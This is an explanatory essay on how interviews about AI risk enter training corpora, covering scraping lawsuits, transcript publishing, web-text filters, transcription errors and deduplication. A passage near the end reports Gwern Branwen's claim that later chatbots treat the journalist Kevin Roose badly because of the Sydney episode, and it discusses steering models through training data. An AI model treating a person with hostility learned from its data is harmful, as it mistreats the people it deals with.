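YouTube's terms forbid users to download its content without clear permission. Creator Handbook describes a channel setting, available since December 2024, that creators can use to let other companies train AI on their videos. The setting is off by default, so creators who do nothing withhold permission, although Tubefilter calls it an opt-out. It does not block downloads, and it was introduced after many of the collections above were made. It also does not restrict Google's own use of the videos.

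Some creators are not much bothered. In The Star's *Google is training AI tools on YouTube videos. Creators aren't happy* (2025), a creator named Tran, whose YouTube business took in about US$1 million in 2024, did not see Google's training as a reason to give up. Others object. David Pakman, whose political talk show has over 15,000 videos in *The Atlantic*'s datasets, told Nieman Lab that this was "large-scale extraction of intellectual property without consent". Sam Seder, who hosts a similar show, doesn't mind when other YouTubers use his clips, because they add commentary and he can see who they are, but he thinks AI companies give nothing back.

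#### Fair use

AI companies argue that training is fair use because a model uses a work very differently than its audience does. According to Confino, Meta's lawyers relied on a 2015 ruling that let Google copy books without a licence to build a search engine. OpenAI told Britain's House of Lords in 2023 that it would be "impossible" to train leading models without copyrighted material. A creator could reply that a company that needs copyrighted material can pay for it.

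In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on the use of books to train AI (Dinçer, 2025, *June 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*). In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge found that buying books, scanning them and training on them was fair use, but that this did not excuse Anthropic's use of pirated copies. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge found Meta's training to be fair use even though some of the copies were pirated, because the authors had not shown that the training harmed the market for their books.

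Under the reasoning in *Kadrey*, podcasters could still argue market harm. Mondaq's *Court Sides With Meta On Fair Use And DMCA Questions* reports that the judge, Vince Chhabria, rejected as circular the idea that losing a fee for training data counts as market harm. But he accepted that a model's output might compete indirectly with the originals, and he expected later plaintiffs to bring better evidence. A podcaster could try to show that people ask an assistant for a guest's main arguments instead of listening to the episode. However, neither judge ruled on recordings from YouTube, and they disagreed about how much the source of a copy matters.

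#### Bypassing the download protections

Most of the recent suits avoid the fair use question by objecting to the download itself. Section 1201(a) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Some courts have read this to mean that a company can break the rule even if its later use of the work is fair use. These claims are also more practical for creators, who must register a video with the US Copyright Office before suing for infringement but not before suing for circumvention. Seder, who often uploads five videos a day, told Nieman Lab that he could not afford to register them.

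The difficulty is that anyone can watch the videos. Christopher Cordova sued fellow YouTuber Jonathan Huneault for taking clips from his channel, allegedly with a tool that defeats YouTube's "rolling cipher", which scrambles and keeps changing the addresses of its video streams. In an early ruling on the issue, Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi let the claim go ahead. Thubron's *YouTube reaction videos could face lawsuits over ripped footage* quotes her view that it is "immaterial" whether the public can view the videos, since the measures are there to prevent downloading.

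McCarthy (2026), in *This Week in the "DMCA Eating Copyright Law"*, thinks this is a serious mistake. Nearly every modern website uses changing addresses, encryption or limits on automated visits. If all of these count as access controls, he argues, much ordinary data collection becomes illegal, and platforms can write their own preferences into federal law. He points to two older appeals cases, *Chamberlain v. Skylink* and *Storage Technology v. Custom Hardware*, in which the courts worried about this and looked for a limit. Other courts have disagreed with them, so a higher court may eventually have to decide.

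Apple made a similar argument when the owners of three YouTube channels, including h3h3Productions, sued it in April 2026. They allege that it used automated programs with changing internet addresses to download videos for training. HotHardware's *Apple Defends Scraping YouTube Videos For AI Training In Copyright Case* quotes Apple's description of a public video: "No password. No payment. No lock. No key." Apple said that YouTube's measures restrict what people do with a video rather than control access to it. The distinction matters because the DMCA bans bypassing access controls, but for measures that only prevent copying, it bans selling or supplying tools to bypass them. *Apple Says YouTube's Bad Protections Doom AI Scraping Suit* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that Apple also called the protections "ineffective" and argued that the law therefore did not cover them.

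Judge Richard Seeborg ruled that Apple must face a lawsuit over scraping YouTube videos. According to TechCentral.ie's *Lawsuit against Apple over scraping YouTube videos to go ahead*, he found that YouTube's measures restrict access to the platform and its streaming technology, and that getting the videos another way can circumvent those measures. MediaPost reported the ruling on 12 October 2026 in *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping*.

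Several other judges have also let such suits proceed. In August 2026, a suit against Snap survived, as did a claim that the music generator Suno bypassed YouTube's protections to obtain songs (Moreno, 2026, *Suno Loses Bid To Dismiss Artists' AI Copyright Claims*). On 2 October, a judge refused to dismiss the case against ByteDance, finding it plausible that the company had circumvented at least some of the protections (Atkins, 2026, *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*). Lidgett (2026) reported on 2 November in *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says* that a New York judge had let a suit against Runway continue. In October, suits over YouTube videos were also pending against OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Amazon.

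These are all early rulings, made at a stage when a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation. None is a finding that a company did what its accusers say. Still, creators have done better with this claim than with some earlier ones. David Millette, a YouTuber, sued Nvidia in 2024 after the Cosmos leak, with claims that 404 Media described as unjust enrichment and unfair competition. A court dismissed the case, according to Tubefilter.

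#### Contracts and licences

A platform can also sue over its terms of service. National Law Review's *Terms of Service Just Got Teeth* (2026) describes a September ruling that let Reddit pursue most of its claims against Anthropic for collecting users' posts. Anthropic had argued that these were really copyright claims. The ruling suggests that Google could bring a contract claim over YouTube, though if the *Times* account is right, Google has a reason to avoid questions about its own training.

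Licensing content is an alternative to transcribing YouTube videos. Reddit has licensing agreements with Google and OpenAI. Vox Media, which publishes the technology site The Verge and its podcast *The Vergecast*, signed a deal with OpenAI in May 2024 that covers the use of its content in products such as ChatGPT. The price is not public, and Nieman Lab described the deal without specifying whether "content" includes podcast recordings.

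The rulings on YouTube's protections may matter less for podcasts, because most shows also distribute their episodes through a public feed, from which any podcast app can download an ordinary audio file. A company that downloads the file from the feed doesn't have to defeat YouTube's rolling cipher. It would still need a licence or a fair use defence for the copy, but podcasters might not be able to bring the circumvention claim that has worked best for YouTubers.

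### What this implies for interviews about AI risk

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the million hours used to train the original model cannot have included Patel's interview with Shulman, which came out that June. Earlier material, such as Computerphile's videos with Robert Miles or Lex Fridman's interviews, could have been included. Later OpenAI models could have trained on newer recordings, but the *Times* account does not cover those models.

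*The Atlantic*'s datasets include long conversations, such as episodes of *The Vergecast*, The Verge's interviews with technology executives such as Mark Zuckerberg, and thousands of videos from political talk shows. But a popular show is not necessarily included. Nieman Lab found no videos from the conservative commentator Steven Crowder or from *The Rubin Report*, and only 460 from Ben Shapiro, who has over 7 million subscribers. Pakman appears more than thirty times as often as Shapiro, with fewer than half as many subscribers. Anyone can look up the Dwarkesh Podcast or Miles's channel in *The Atlantic*'s tool, though a match would show only that a dataset lists the videos.

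Any estimate of how much of OpenAI's reported collection was about AI risk is mostly guesswork. If it was one hour in ten thousand, that would be 100 hours, or 1.2 million tokens, about what a single on-topic search term could have added to the Pile. The figure could be many times higher if staff chose technical interviews and lectures because they wanted articulate speech, but the published accounts don't describe how they chose.

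Of these companies, Google seems the most likely to have trained an assistant on a large amount of this discussion. It holds the recordings, its terms allow it to use them, and it has reportedly used "a subset" of YouTube for Gemini. But that subset could leave out every interview mentioned here.

The lawsuits may produce better evidence if they reach discovery, when the companies may have to hand over lists of the videos they downloaded and the models they trained on them. But the plaintiffs run comedy, golf and music channels, so they have no particular reason to ask about videos on AI risk, and courts often let companies keep such lists confidential.

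## Transcripts published by 80,000 Hours, AXRP and Dwarkesh

The 80,000 Hours Podcast, AXRP and the Dwarkesh Podcast publish full transcripts on open web pages, so a company doesn't need a speech recogniser to turn these interviews about AI risk into text. Like blog posts, the transcripts reach a training corpus through Common Crawl and a series of filters. Depending on the filter, their share of the corpus rises or falls.

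### How the three shows make their text

80,000 Hours is a non-profit organisation that advises people on how to do good with their careers. Its podcast began partly because the host, Rob Wiblin, wanted to avoid writing articles. In an interview on 80,000 Hours' second show, he explains that he kept having to summarise his conversations with experts on global problems, so he started releasing the recordings instead. The podcast started in 2017 and had about 127,000 subscribers when 80,000 Hours posted an update about it in late 2025.

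80,000 Hours released episode 243, an interview with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in May 2026. An older 80,000 Hours post, apparently an April Fools' joke offering computer-read audio of the podcast's transcripts, gives a total of 146 episodes and over 300 hours, or about two hours per episode. At that length, 243 episodes would be roughly 500 hours of speech and 6 million tokens. In its 2025 update, 80,000 Hours expected around 80% of episodes to be about AI "for the foreseeable future". Many of the older episodes are about other problems, so the share on AI risk in the whole catalogue must be well below 80%.

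Staff and guests both work on the 80,000 Hours transcripts, and the staff are named in the show notes. Guests can see the questions in advance, read the transcript after the recording, cut anything and re-record sections. The producer, Keiran Harris, also moves the most important or engaging parts of a conversation to the front. The published text is therefore closer to an article that the guest has approved than to a record of the original conversation.

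AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, is much narrower. "X-risk" means existential risk, here the risk that AI permanently ruins humanity's future. Daniel Filan launched the show in December 2020 with interviews of three researchers about their papers, and put the transcripts on its website from the start. By the end of June 2026, the site listed 58 episodes, nearly all on technical safety research or AI policy. If the episodes averaged an hour and a half, their transcripts would total about a million tokens. Filan credits Amber Dawn Ace with helping with transcription since August 2022.

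The transcripts also appear on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI-safety researchers, where the user DanielFilan had collected 56 of them under the title *AXRP* by May 2026. Most have few or no comments, so the text is nearly the same at both addresses. Deduplication may remove one of the two copies from a training corpus.

The Dwarkesh Podcast covers AI alongside other subjects such as genetics, so only part of it is about AI risk. In the show's Apple Podcasts listing (Patel, *Dwarkesh Podcast*), the notes for an interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refer listeners to the transcript. Patel may use AI to help make the transcripts. The technology newsletter Every interviewed him in July 2024, and its *Transcript* (2024) has a segment on how he uses AI after recording. Every reports that he adopted AI for this work before it was good enough to be useful. This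 doesn't establish that he uses speech recognition to produce the first draft of a transcript, though that would be the obvious use.

One of Patel's transcripts came before its recording. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer known for predicting early that larger models would keep improving, agreed to an interview only if Patel published no audio or video of him. According to Branwen's *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, they talked for several hours in August 2024, then prepared a text of over 15,000 words, rearranging some questions, removing padding and adding links. Patel later performed this text on camera with a friend, Chris Painter, and replaced Painter with an animated figure. A company that ran speech recognition on the video would therefore get the edited text, without the original conversation's false starts.

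### From a web page to a corpus

The first condition is permission. A site's owner can ask crawlers to stay away in a public file called robots.txt, and Common Crawl's crawler obeys it. Substack, the newsletter service Patel uses, also has a setting that lets writers ask AI companies not to train on their posts. Both requests can be ignored, and pages that Common Crawl captured before a ban generally stay in its archive. A ban also covers only one site. If Filan banned crawlers from his own website, they could still collect the transcripts from the Alignment Forum unless it banned them too.

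The page must then be readable without a login or much extra software. Branwen, in *Writing for LLMs So They Listen*, advises writers to avoid login walls, blanket robots.txt bans and pages that load their text slowly with JavaScript. He rates LessWrong, a forum closely linked to the Alignment Forum, as reasonably accessible. Only paying subscribers can read Every's transcript of its own interview with Patel, so a crawler would get the list of topics and little else.

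Next, the corpus builders extract the text from the page, which may include more than the conversation. The page for Patel's interview with Branwen, *Gwern*, starts with an introduction, links to podcast apps, three advertisements and a list of 23 timestamps. One of the advertisements is for a company that sells post-training services to AI labs. Extraction programs try to remove menus and other clutter, but an advertisement written in normal paragraphs looks like any other text. The excerpt from *The Jordan Harbinger Show* that Tice and colleagues found in their training data was also mostly an advertisement.

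#### A few lines under three rules

After extraction, simple rules filter the text without analysing its meaning. Google's C4, an influential corpus from 2019, includes a line only if it has at least five words and ends in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or closing quotation mark. In the Branwen interview, Patel asks about his forecasts, "Was there a time that you felt you had updated too far?" The answer begins, "Yeah, there were a few times I thought I had overshot." Both lines pass, with twelve and eleven words.

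But Patel's page puts each speaker's name on its own line, and C4 removes these lines because they are too short and have no punctuation. This leaves the questions and answers without names. C4 also removes short reactions, such as Patel's reply of "Interesting." to a story about the Roman poet Lucretius.

If the same words appear as captions without punctuation or capitals, a single caption might read "had updated too far yeah there were a few", which runs the question into the answer. No line ends in a punctuation mark, so the rule deletes the whole interview.

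FineWeb, a 2024 corpus from the AI company Hugging Face, has a milder rule that removes a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation. Patel's page passes easily and this time keeps the lines with the names, but the captions still fail.

The third rule comes from Gopher, a 2021 language model by Google's DeepMind, and requires an average word length of three to ten characters. The two quoted lines average 3.7 letters a word, so both the transcript and the captions pass. A long interview is unlikely to average fewer than three characters a word, even though speech has many short words.

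| Version of the same words | C4's line rule | FineWeb's 12% rule | Gopher's word-length rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited transcript on Patel's page | Speech stays, names go | Passes with names | Passes |
| Captions without punctuation | Nothing is left | Removed | Passes |

Punctuation matters more here than the accuracy of the words. Even perfectly accurate captions would fail two of the three rules if they had no punctuation, while a punctuated transcript full of misheard names would pass them all. This is a problem for raw captions like those Kuehne and colleagues collected in 2019, but much less so for Whisper's output or for punctuated captions like those of the Yudkowsky interview on Glasp. A developer who collects captions separately, as EleutherAI did, can skip these rules.

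Whether speaker names survive depends on the transcript's layout. 80,000 Hours puts the full name and a colon at the start of every paragraph, even when the same person is still talking, so a rule that checks the end of a line cannot remove the name. The repetition also keeps the names present when a long transcript is split into pieces. A 2,048-token piece, the size Tice and colleagues used in pretraining, holds about ten minutes of speech, and any ten minutes of an 80,000 Hours transcript will name the speakers several times. Branwen's own copy of his interview shortens the names to D and G after the first exchange, so most pieces of it would contain only those letters.

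### How common transcripts are on the web

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) gives the best estimate of how much of the web is transcripts. It sorts web pages into 24 formats, one of which is "audio transcript". That category covers podcasts, lectures and speeches, but also court hearings, films and newspaper interviews, so much of it was never a podcast or video.

To sort the pages, they had Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, label a sample, then trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce its labels. On pages where the large model was fairly confident, the classifier chose the same format 92% of the time. The classifier reads at most 8,192 tokens, or about the first forty minutes of an interview, which should be enough to recognise the format.

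The dataset started as 1.64 trillion tokens of text extracted from Common Crawl. Filtering rules and deduplication cut this to 200 billion tokens, about 12% of the original. Audio transcripts made up 2.5% of what remained, or 5 billion tokens, and personal blogs made up 22.9%.

Wettig and colleagues then compared two classifiers that developers use to pick the best documents. FineWeb-Edu's is a small language model that learned from a larger one to score how educational a page is. DCLM's is a simpler model that works from single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It was trained to recognise text that resembles a reference set, made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Wettig and colleagues kept the 30 billion tokens that each classifier scored highest. They also looked for the mix of formats that would give the best results on two standard tests.

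| Format | Before selection | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM | Best mix for the two tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio transcript | 2.5% | 1.7% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| Knowledge article | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% | 6.2% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% | 16.9% |
| Essays and other nonfiction | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% | 4.5% |
| Comment section | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Truncated page | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

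These shares can be turned into the chance that a piece of transcript survives:

surviving fraction = (share after × 30 billion) / (share before × 200 billion)

This gives transcripts a 10% chance of passing the FineWeb-Edu filter and a 31% chance of passing DCLM's, compared with 15% for the average text. DCLM's reference set probably explains much of the difference, since it contains conversations in which one side asks and the other explains, much like an interview. DCLM also favours question-and-answer forums and comment sections. FineWeb-Edu favours text that looks like a textbook, so greetings, jokes and advertisements presumably count against a podcast.

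A transcript's subject also affects whether it survives filtering. FineWeb-Edu almost quadruples the share of science and technology pages, and DCLM doubles it. Wettig and colleagues found that topic and format are nearly independent of each other, so multiplying the two effects gives a rough guess at survival rates. A transcript on science and technology would survive about 40% of the time with FineWeb-Edu and 60% with DCLM. If the classifier put an interview about AI risk under politics instead, the figures would be about 11% and 48%. An AXRP episode on interpretability research might therefore be much more likely to survive than a discussion of AI treaties, at least with FineWeb-Edu.

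Such averages are a poor guide to any one page, especially with DCLM. Wettig and colleagues trained models on documents chosen at random, but with the same mix of topics and formats as each filter's output. These models gained 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average benefit on tests but only 35% of DCLM's, which suggests that DCLM's choice of individual documents matters a lot.

Publishing the transcript also helps keep a show's page from being filtered out. A page that only describes a recording counts as truncated, as does a page behind a paywall, and DCLM cuts the share of truncated pages by more than three quarters.

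#### Transcripts and test scores

The last column of the table shows how small a share transcripts had in the mix of formats that Wettig and colleagues predicted would do best on two tests, MMLU and HellaSwag. Audio transcripts made up only 0.1% of that mix, about one twenty-fifth of their original share, while academic writing had more than six times its original share. The prediction was based on the results of training 512 very small models, each on a different random mix of formats. MMLU consists of exam questions from many subjects, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible way to continue a description of an everyday situation.

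Developers have some reason to follow this recipe. When the team combined its mixes of topics and formats with the FineWeb-Edu filter, average scores across nine tests rose from 54.2% to 56.2%. But the team warns that its predictions are noisy and may not carry over to larger models. Neither target test measures whether a model can follow a long argument between two people, the skill that transcripts seem most likely to improve, so a developer that cared about conversation might choose a very different mix.

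#### What this means for known corpora

Tice and colleagues took their pretraining web text from DCLM. If audio transcripts also made up 5.1% of it, their 500 billion tokens would include about 25 billion tokens of transcripts, roughly twice what OpenAI's reported million hours of YouTube would produce. The real share may differ because the two teams prepared their data differently. Still, a developer can train a model on a large amount of transcribed speech without collecting any data from YouTube.

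The three shows are a very small part of this text. Sizes are hard to compare using lists of the biggest websites because the web has so many small ones. The 200 billion tokens include text from 18,500 sites with more than 1,000 documents each and 14.7 million sites with fewer. AXRP's website has about sixty posts, so it must be in the second group. Only a search of C4, FineWeb or DCLM would show whether a given episode passed the filters.

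### What an interview contains that an essay lacks

An interview can show someone answering a person who is not convinced, while an essay usually gives only the writer's conclusions. When Branwen tells Patel that intelligence is a search over a huge number of small programs, with no master algorithm behind it, Patel objects that his smartest friends seem to have a general ability: "They've just got more juice." Branwen replies that they have more computing power to search with. Patel then asks why intelligence took so long to evolve if it is so useful. A model trained on this passage gets the claim together with both objections and Branwen's answers.

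In the interview, Branwen also describes having been wrong. He says he once thought it ludicrous that enough computing power would by itself lead to the right algorithms, and that he changed his mind gradually as results came in. Research papers, he says, hide this kind of trial and error behind "a nice sounding story". The edited transcript also keeps his hesitation. When Patel asks if he really expects AI to write essays as good as his within two or three years, the published answer still starts with "Ehmm…".

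How much disagreement a transcript contains depends on the host. Wiblin avoids the adversarial style of news interviews. He argues in the 80,000 Hours interview that guests speak more openly when they can cut things later, and that an experienced guest can dodge hostile questions anyway. Both points are plausible, and the method probably produces clearer explanations. But it also lets guests remove awkward concessions, and Harris says the show wants to present the best version of guests' views. Removing those concessions makes it harder for a reader or a model to learn where an argument is weak.

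The choice of guests matters at least as much. In comments on the 2025 update from 80,000 Hours, one listener complained that the AI episodes keep going over the same questions, and another suggested inviting sceptics such as François Chollet, Richard Sutton and Yann LeCun. A team member replied that they had also begun to worry that the show was too narrow and repetitive. A corpus that kept every episode would contain many careful versions of similar arguments and fewer arguments from people who reject the premises.

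The order of a conversation may make a transcript weaker training text. Branwen advises writers to say that a quotation is wrong before they quote it, because a model predicts text in order and would otherwise learn the error before the correction. In an interview, the guest makes a claim before the host objects to it. The claim and the objection will usually be in the same piece of training text if they are a few minutes apart, but not if the host returns to the point an hour later. Branwen bases his advice on how models train and offers no experiment to support it.

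### Speaking for future models

Some people now write or speak with future models in mind. In the interview, Patel quotes Branwen's earlier comment about getting one's work into training data: "there has never been a more vital hinge-y time to write." He asks whether Branwen means that writers can steer the models or that the models will preserve the writers' personalities and values. Branwen says he means both, and adds, "By writing, you are voting on the future of the Shoggoth", using a nickname for language models taken from a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. He argues that a value nobody has expressed in text does not exist for the AI.

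Branwen's example is Kevin Roose, a journalist who in 2023 published a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's chatbot, which called itself Sydney. Branwen claims that later models from several companies treat Roose badly because they learned about this episode. Even if he is right, this is weak evidence about ordinary writers or podcast guests, because Roose's conversation was news around the world and would have appeared in thousands of places in the models' training text.

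In *Writing for LLMs So They Listen*, which he describes as speculation, Branwen recommends recording things nobody else has written down, such as personal experience, unusual preferences and the dead ends on the way to an answer. Long interviews draw these out well. He also thinks length may be an advantage, because long texts are scarce and a model doesn't get bored. He sees less value in current news and politics, which he expects corpora to contain too much of already, so a podcast that reacts to each week's AI announcements would add little.

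Branwen is also sceptical of trying to improve models by writing stories about well-behaved AI. He argues that a self-fulfilling prophecy works only on those who believe it, and that a capable model can tell that such a story is fiction or a trick. He suspects that models learn to keep fact and fiction separate, which is why they never suggest travelling to work by the magical fireplaces in *Harry Potter*. If he is right, a sincere warning in a podcast could affect a model more than a novel about a murderous robot, because the warning is nonfiction. Interviews about AI risk would then matter more to the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis than their small number of tokens suggests. But his evidence comes mostly from prompting models, and training on many documents could work differently.

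In *Writing For The AIs*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten doubts that writing for AI can achieve much. He considers whether an essay on his views about religion could influence a future AI that was no longer bound by the training that shapes its values today. If the AI averaged everything in its corpus, his essay would have almost no effect. If it reasoned through the question itself, it would soon get further than his essay had. The essay would matter only if the AI gave good arguments extra weight but still needed someone else to make them.

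Alexander appears to be right on the first point, because Branwen's interview is about 20,000 tokens, or one in 500 million of a ten-trillion-token corpus. If Branwen had said the opposite, an average over the whole corpus would not change noticeably. But his words could be a large part of the relevant text when a model is asked specifically about him, or about a theory that few other people have discussed. Most arguments about AI takeover are now common, so a guest who repeats them on a fourth podcast probably adds less than one who raises a new objection.

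## Several transcripts of one interview

A popular interview about AI risk often has several transcripts online, because the show, its listeners and various apps each make one. Corpus builders try to remove repeated text, but their programs recognise it by the wording. Two transcripts of the same conversation can therefore count as different documents if transcription errors make their wording different enough.

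### Lex Fridman's podcast

Lex Fridman is a computer scientist who interviews scientists, executives and politicians, often for three hours or more. In *Dan Kokotov*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast about speech recognition, he says he plans to add captions and transcripts to past and future episodes because quite a few people have asked for them.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and one of OpenAI's founders, made his own set of transcripts. According to his *Lexicap* page, he took the list of episodes from YouTube, downloaded the audio with yt-dlp and transcribed it with the large version of Whisper. The download and the transcription each took a single command. The page is undated, but Whisper came out in 2022 and the list stops at episode 325, so he probably made the transcripts late that year. They cover 319 of the 325 episodes, including interviews with Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell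 and Max Tegmark, who have all written about AI risk.

Karpathy offers the captions as a single download, and others have turned them into datasets on Hugging Face's site, where developers share data and models. *Dataset Card for "lex_fridman_podcast"* describes one with about 803,000 entries, each a short stretch of transcript with the episode's title, the guest's name and the time. At roughly ten words an entry, that is 8 million words, or 11 million tokens. Another, called *lex fridman podcast*, has only the episode title, the text and a link to that moment in the recording. The full text of one row is "He is a professor here at MIT." A developer would have to rejoin the rows before a model could learn anything from an interview's argument. These datasets show that the transcripts are easy to get, but not that anyone has trained a language model on them.

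The Lex Fridman Podcast now publishes official transcripts too, with speakers' names and clickable timestamps. A note at the top says the text is "human generated" and may have errors. The official transcripts go back at least to episode 390, with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Any episode before number 326 that also has an official transcript would exist in at least two versions, one made by people and one by Whisper.

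Fridman interviewed Yudkowsky in episode 368, released on 30 March 2023, too late for Lexicap. Fridman's page for the episode has links, sponsors and a list of the books they mention. Other sites, including Glasp, TwinMind and Summify, offer summaries written by software. These condense the three-hour conversation and tend to keep the conclusions but omit the discussion. Summify's summary, for instance, includes the sentence "AI superintelligence poses an existential threat", which doesn't attribute the opinion to Yudkowsky or show that Fridman questioned him about it. No deduplication program would match such a page to a transcript, so the summaries add to the number of documents containing the claim that AI is dangerous.

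### The Bankless interview

Bankless is a podcast about cryptocurrency. Its hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, invited Yudkowsky to talk about AI shortly after ChatGPT became popular, and he told them he expected AI to kill everyone. They titled the episode *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023). It came out on 20 February and lasts an hour and 38 minutes. Soon afterwards Yudkowsky answered listeners' questions in a live audio session on Twitter.

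Volunteers transcribed the Bankless interview with Yudkowsky. Two LessWrong users posted a lightly edited transcript without the advertisements. They almost certainly started from a machine draft, because the first version rendered "fission chain" as "fish-and-chain", a mistake a human typist would be unlikely to make. A third user, vonk, posted the *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, also from a machine draft. Vonk spent more than eight hours correcting misheard words, but Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, still called the result "extremely error-laden". About two weeks after the episode, Bensinger posted corrected versions of both transcripts on the Effective Altruism Forum. The LessWrong users later replaced their text with his.

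A crawler could therefore come across the same episode in many places:

| Copy | Maker | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Show notes | Bankless, repeated by podcast directories | A description and links |
| Captions | The uploader or YouTube | The conversation, but a collector must fetch it separately |
| LessWrong post | Volunteers | The conversation with speaker names, and readers' comments |
| Mirror of LessWrong | GreaterWrong | The same text at a second address |
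| Effective Altruism Forum post | Bensinger | The corrected interview and Q&A |
| Podcast app | Metacast | A transcript, probably from speech recognition |

GreaterWrong is an alternative site for reading LessWrong, and its *Full Transcript* was copied automatically from LessWrong. Metacast advertises a transcript of the Bankless episode on its website, though a crawler may not be able to read it without the app.

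### What speech recognition gets wrong

Many of the errors are in names, because a speech recogniser's training data may contain few examples of how a name is spelled. Karpathy's site has two Whisper transcripts of Fridman's interview about speech recognition. The large model's transcript gets the guest's name right, but the smaller model's calls him "Dan Gokodov". The first LessWrong transcript had "Elon Muck" for Elon Musk and misspelled Yudkowsky's first name as "Eleazar" three times.

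Mistakes in ordinary words can do more damage because the text still looks correct. Yudkowsky hoped that AI progress would stop at the technology of early 2023 or one generation later. In the first transcript, he hopes it will stop at the existing technology and then says "This is like the next generation", as if ChatGPT already were the next generation. Bensinger corrected this to "this or the next generation".

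Transcribers sometimes have to choose between recording what a speaker said and correcting the speaker's mistake. Yudkowsky referred to the researcher François Chollet as "Francis". One reader pointed out that fixing the name would make the transcript less accurate. The fix would also make the transcript slightly better training text, because a model would connect the argument with the right person.

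Whisper also leaves out the speakers' names, so Karpathy's transcripts run the host and guest together. Newer programs can separate the voices, a step called diarization, but somebody still has to match each voice to a name. WhisperX, a faster version of Whisper from the University of Oxford, separates voices with an added program, and Willison (2026) notes that Microsoft's VibeVoice has diarization built in.

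Some errors are hallucinations, words the recogniser produces that nobody said. They are more common during silence or background noise. The Twitter session had gaps in its audio, and vonk marked some unclear passages with "[??]". One of these marks replaced the name of Chris Olah, who studies the internal workings of neural networks. Yudkowsky was praising him as one of the few people doing unambiguously good work. Readers could see that a name was missing and supply it, but they might not have noticed if a recogniser had inserted a plausible wrong name.

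#### Measured error rates

Speech recognisers now have word error rates well below 10% on many standard tests, but these tests often use professional speakers and quiet rooms. *Whisper-Based Speech Transcription from Videos Across Multiple Languages for Cross-Cultural Understanding* (Picheny, 2026) reports an average error rate of 29.7% for Whisper on YouTube videos in Spanish, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Turkish, Russian and Hebrew. The Mandarin and Japanese rates are based on characters instead of words. Further training of WhisperX on up to about 200 hours of speech per language reduced the average to 21.7%.

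These rates are probably much higher than for an English podcast, because Whisper trained on far more English than any of these languages (only 11,000 hours of Spanish and 688 of Hebrew) and podcast guests usually have a decent microphone. Picheny's comparison is also biased in both directions. He treated the uploaded captions as correct, so a captioner's tidying counted as Whisper's mistake. But he left out every video where WhisperX and the captions differed by more than 50%, which removed the worst cases.

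Picheny gives no separate rate for hallucinations, but when he trained Whisper further on about ten hours or less per language, the error rate rose, mainly because the model inserted more words that nobody had said. Limiting how much text it could produce for each piece of audio lowered the error rate to 26.0%. WhisperX had an even lower error rate, 24.4%, and hallucinated less. Picheny suggests that it may detect speech better, so it passes less silence and noise to the recogniser.

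The two transcripts of Fridman's introduction to the Kokotov episode are a very small sample of how accurately English interviews are transcribed. They differ twice in the first 107 words, in the guest's surname and in whether Fridman said "and I'm planning" or "and planning". If each transcript made one of the two errors, each has about one error per hundred words. But Fridman was speaking alone, and two people interrupting each other would be harder to transcribe.

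### How a program finds near-copies

Identical documents are easy to find. To find nearly identical ones, developers commonly break each document into overlapping sequences of five words. "Within one standard deviation of my own", from Yudkowsky's reply when Adams asked how he was, contains three of them: "within one standard deviation of", "one standard deviation of my" and "standard deviation of my own". The similarity s of two documents, as *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) defines it, is the overlap between their sets of sequences:

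s = (sequences found in both documents) / (sequences found in either document)

One wrong word in the middle of a text changes all five of the five-word sequences that include it, so similarity falls much faster than accuracy. Without capitals and punctuation, the two versions of Fridman's introduction have 103 and 102 sequences and share 93. Together they have 112 different sequences, so s = 93/112, or 0.83, although the passages differ in only two places.

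Comparing every pair of documents on the web in this way would take far too long, so developers use a shortcut called MinHash. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes the settings used for FineWeb. A hash function turns each five-word sequence into a number that is effectively random but always the same for the same sequence, and the program keeps the smallest number for each document. Every sequence in the two documents is equally likely to have the smallest number overall, so the chance that both documents produce the same minimum equals s, the share of sequences they have in common.

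FineWeb repeats this with 112 different hash functions and divides the results into 14 groups of eight. Two documents match if all eight numbers agree in at least one group. The probability that one group agrees is s^8, so the probability that none of the 14 does is (1 − s^8)^14, and

probability of a match = 1 − (1 − s^8)^14

Penedo and colleagues chose these settings to catch documents that are at least 75% similar. The formula gives a 77% chance of a match at 75% similarity and a 98.8% chance at 85%.

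#### Two transcripts with errors

Suppose two people transcribe the same interview and each gets 5% of the words wrong, at random and independently. A five-word sequence is correct in one transcript with probability 0.95^5, or 77%, and in both with probability 0.95^10, or 60%. If each transcript has 1,000 sequences, they share about 599 and contain 1,401 distinct sequences in total, so s is 599/1,401, or 0.43. FineWeb's program has a 1.5% chance of matching them.

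| Word errors in each transcript | Similarity s | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.83 | 97% |
| 2% | 0.69 | 53% |
| 3% | 0.58 | 17% |
| 5% | 0.43 | 1.5% |
| 10% | 0.21 | under 0.01% |

The outcome changes almost completely as the error rate rises from 1% to 5%, and many transcripts of English podcasts plausibly fall in that range. A perfect transcript and one with 5% errors would have a similarity of 0.63 and match 30% of the time.

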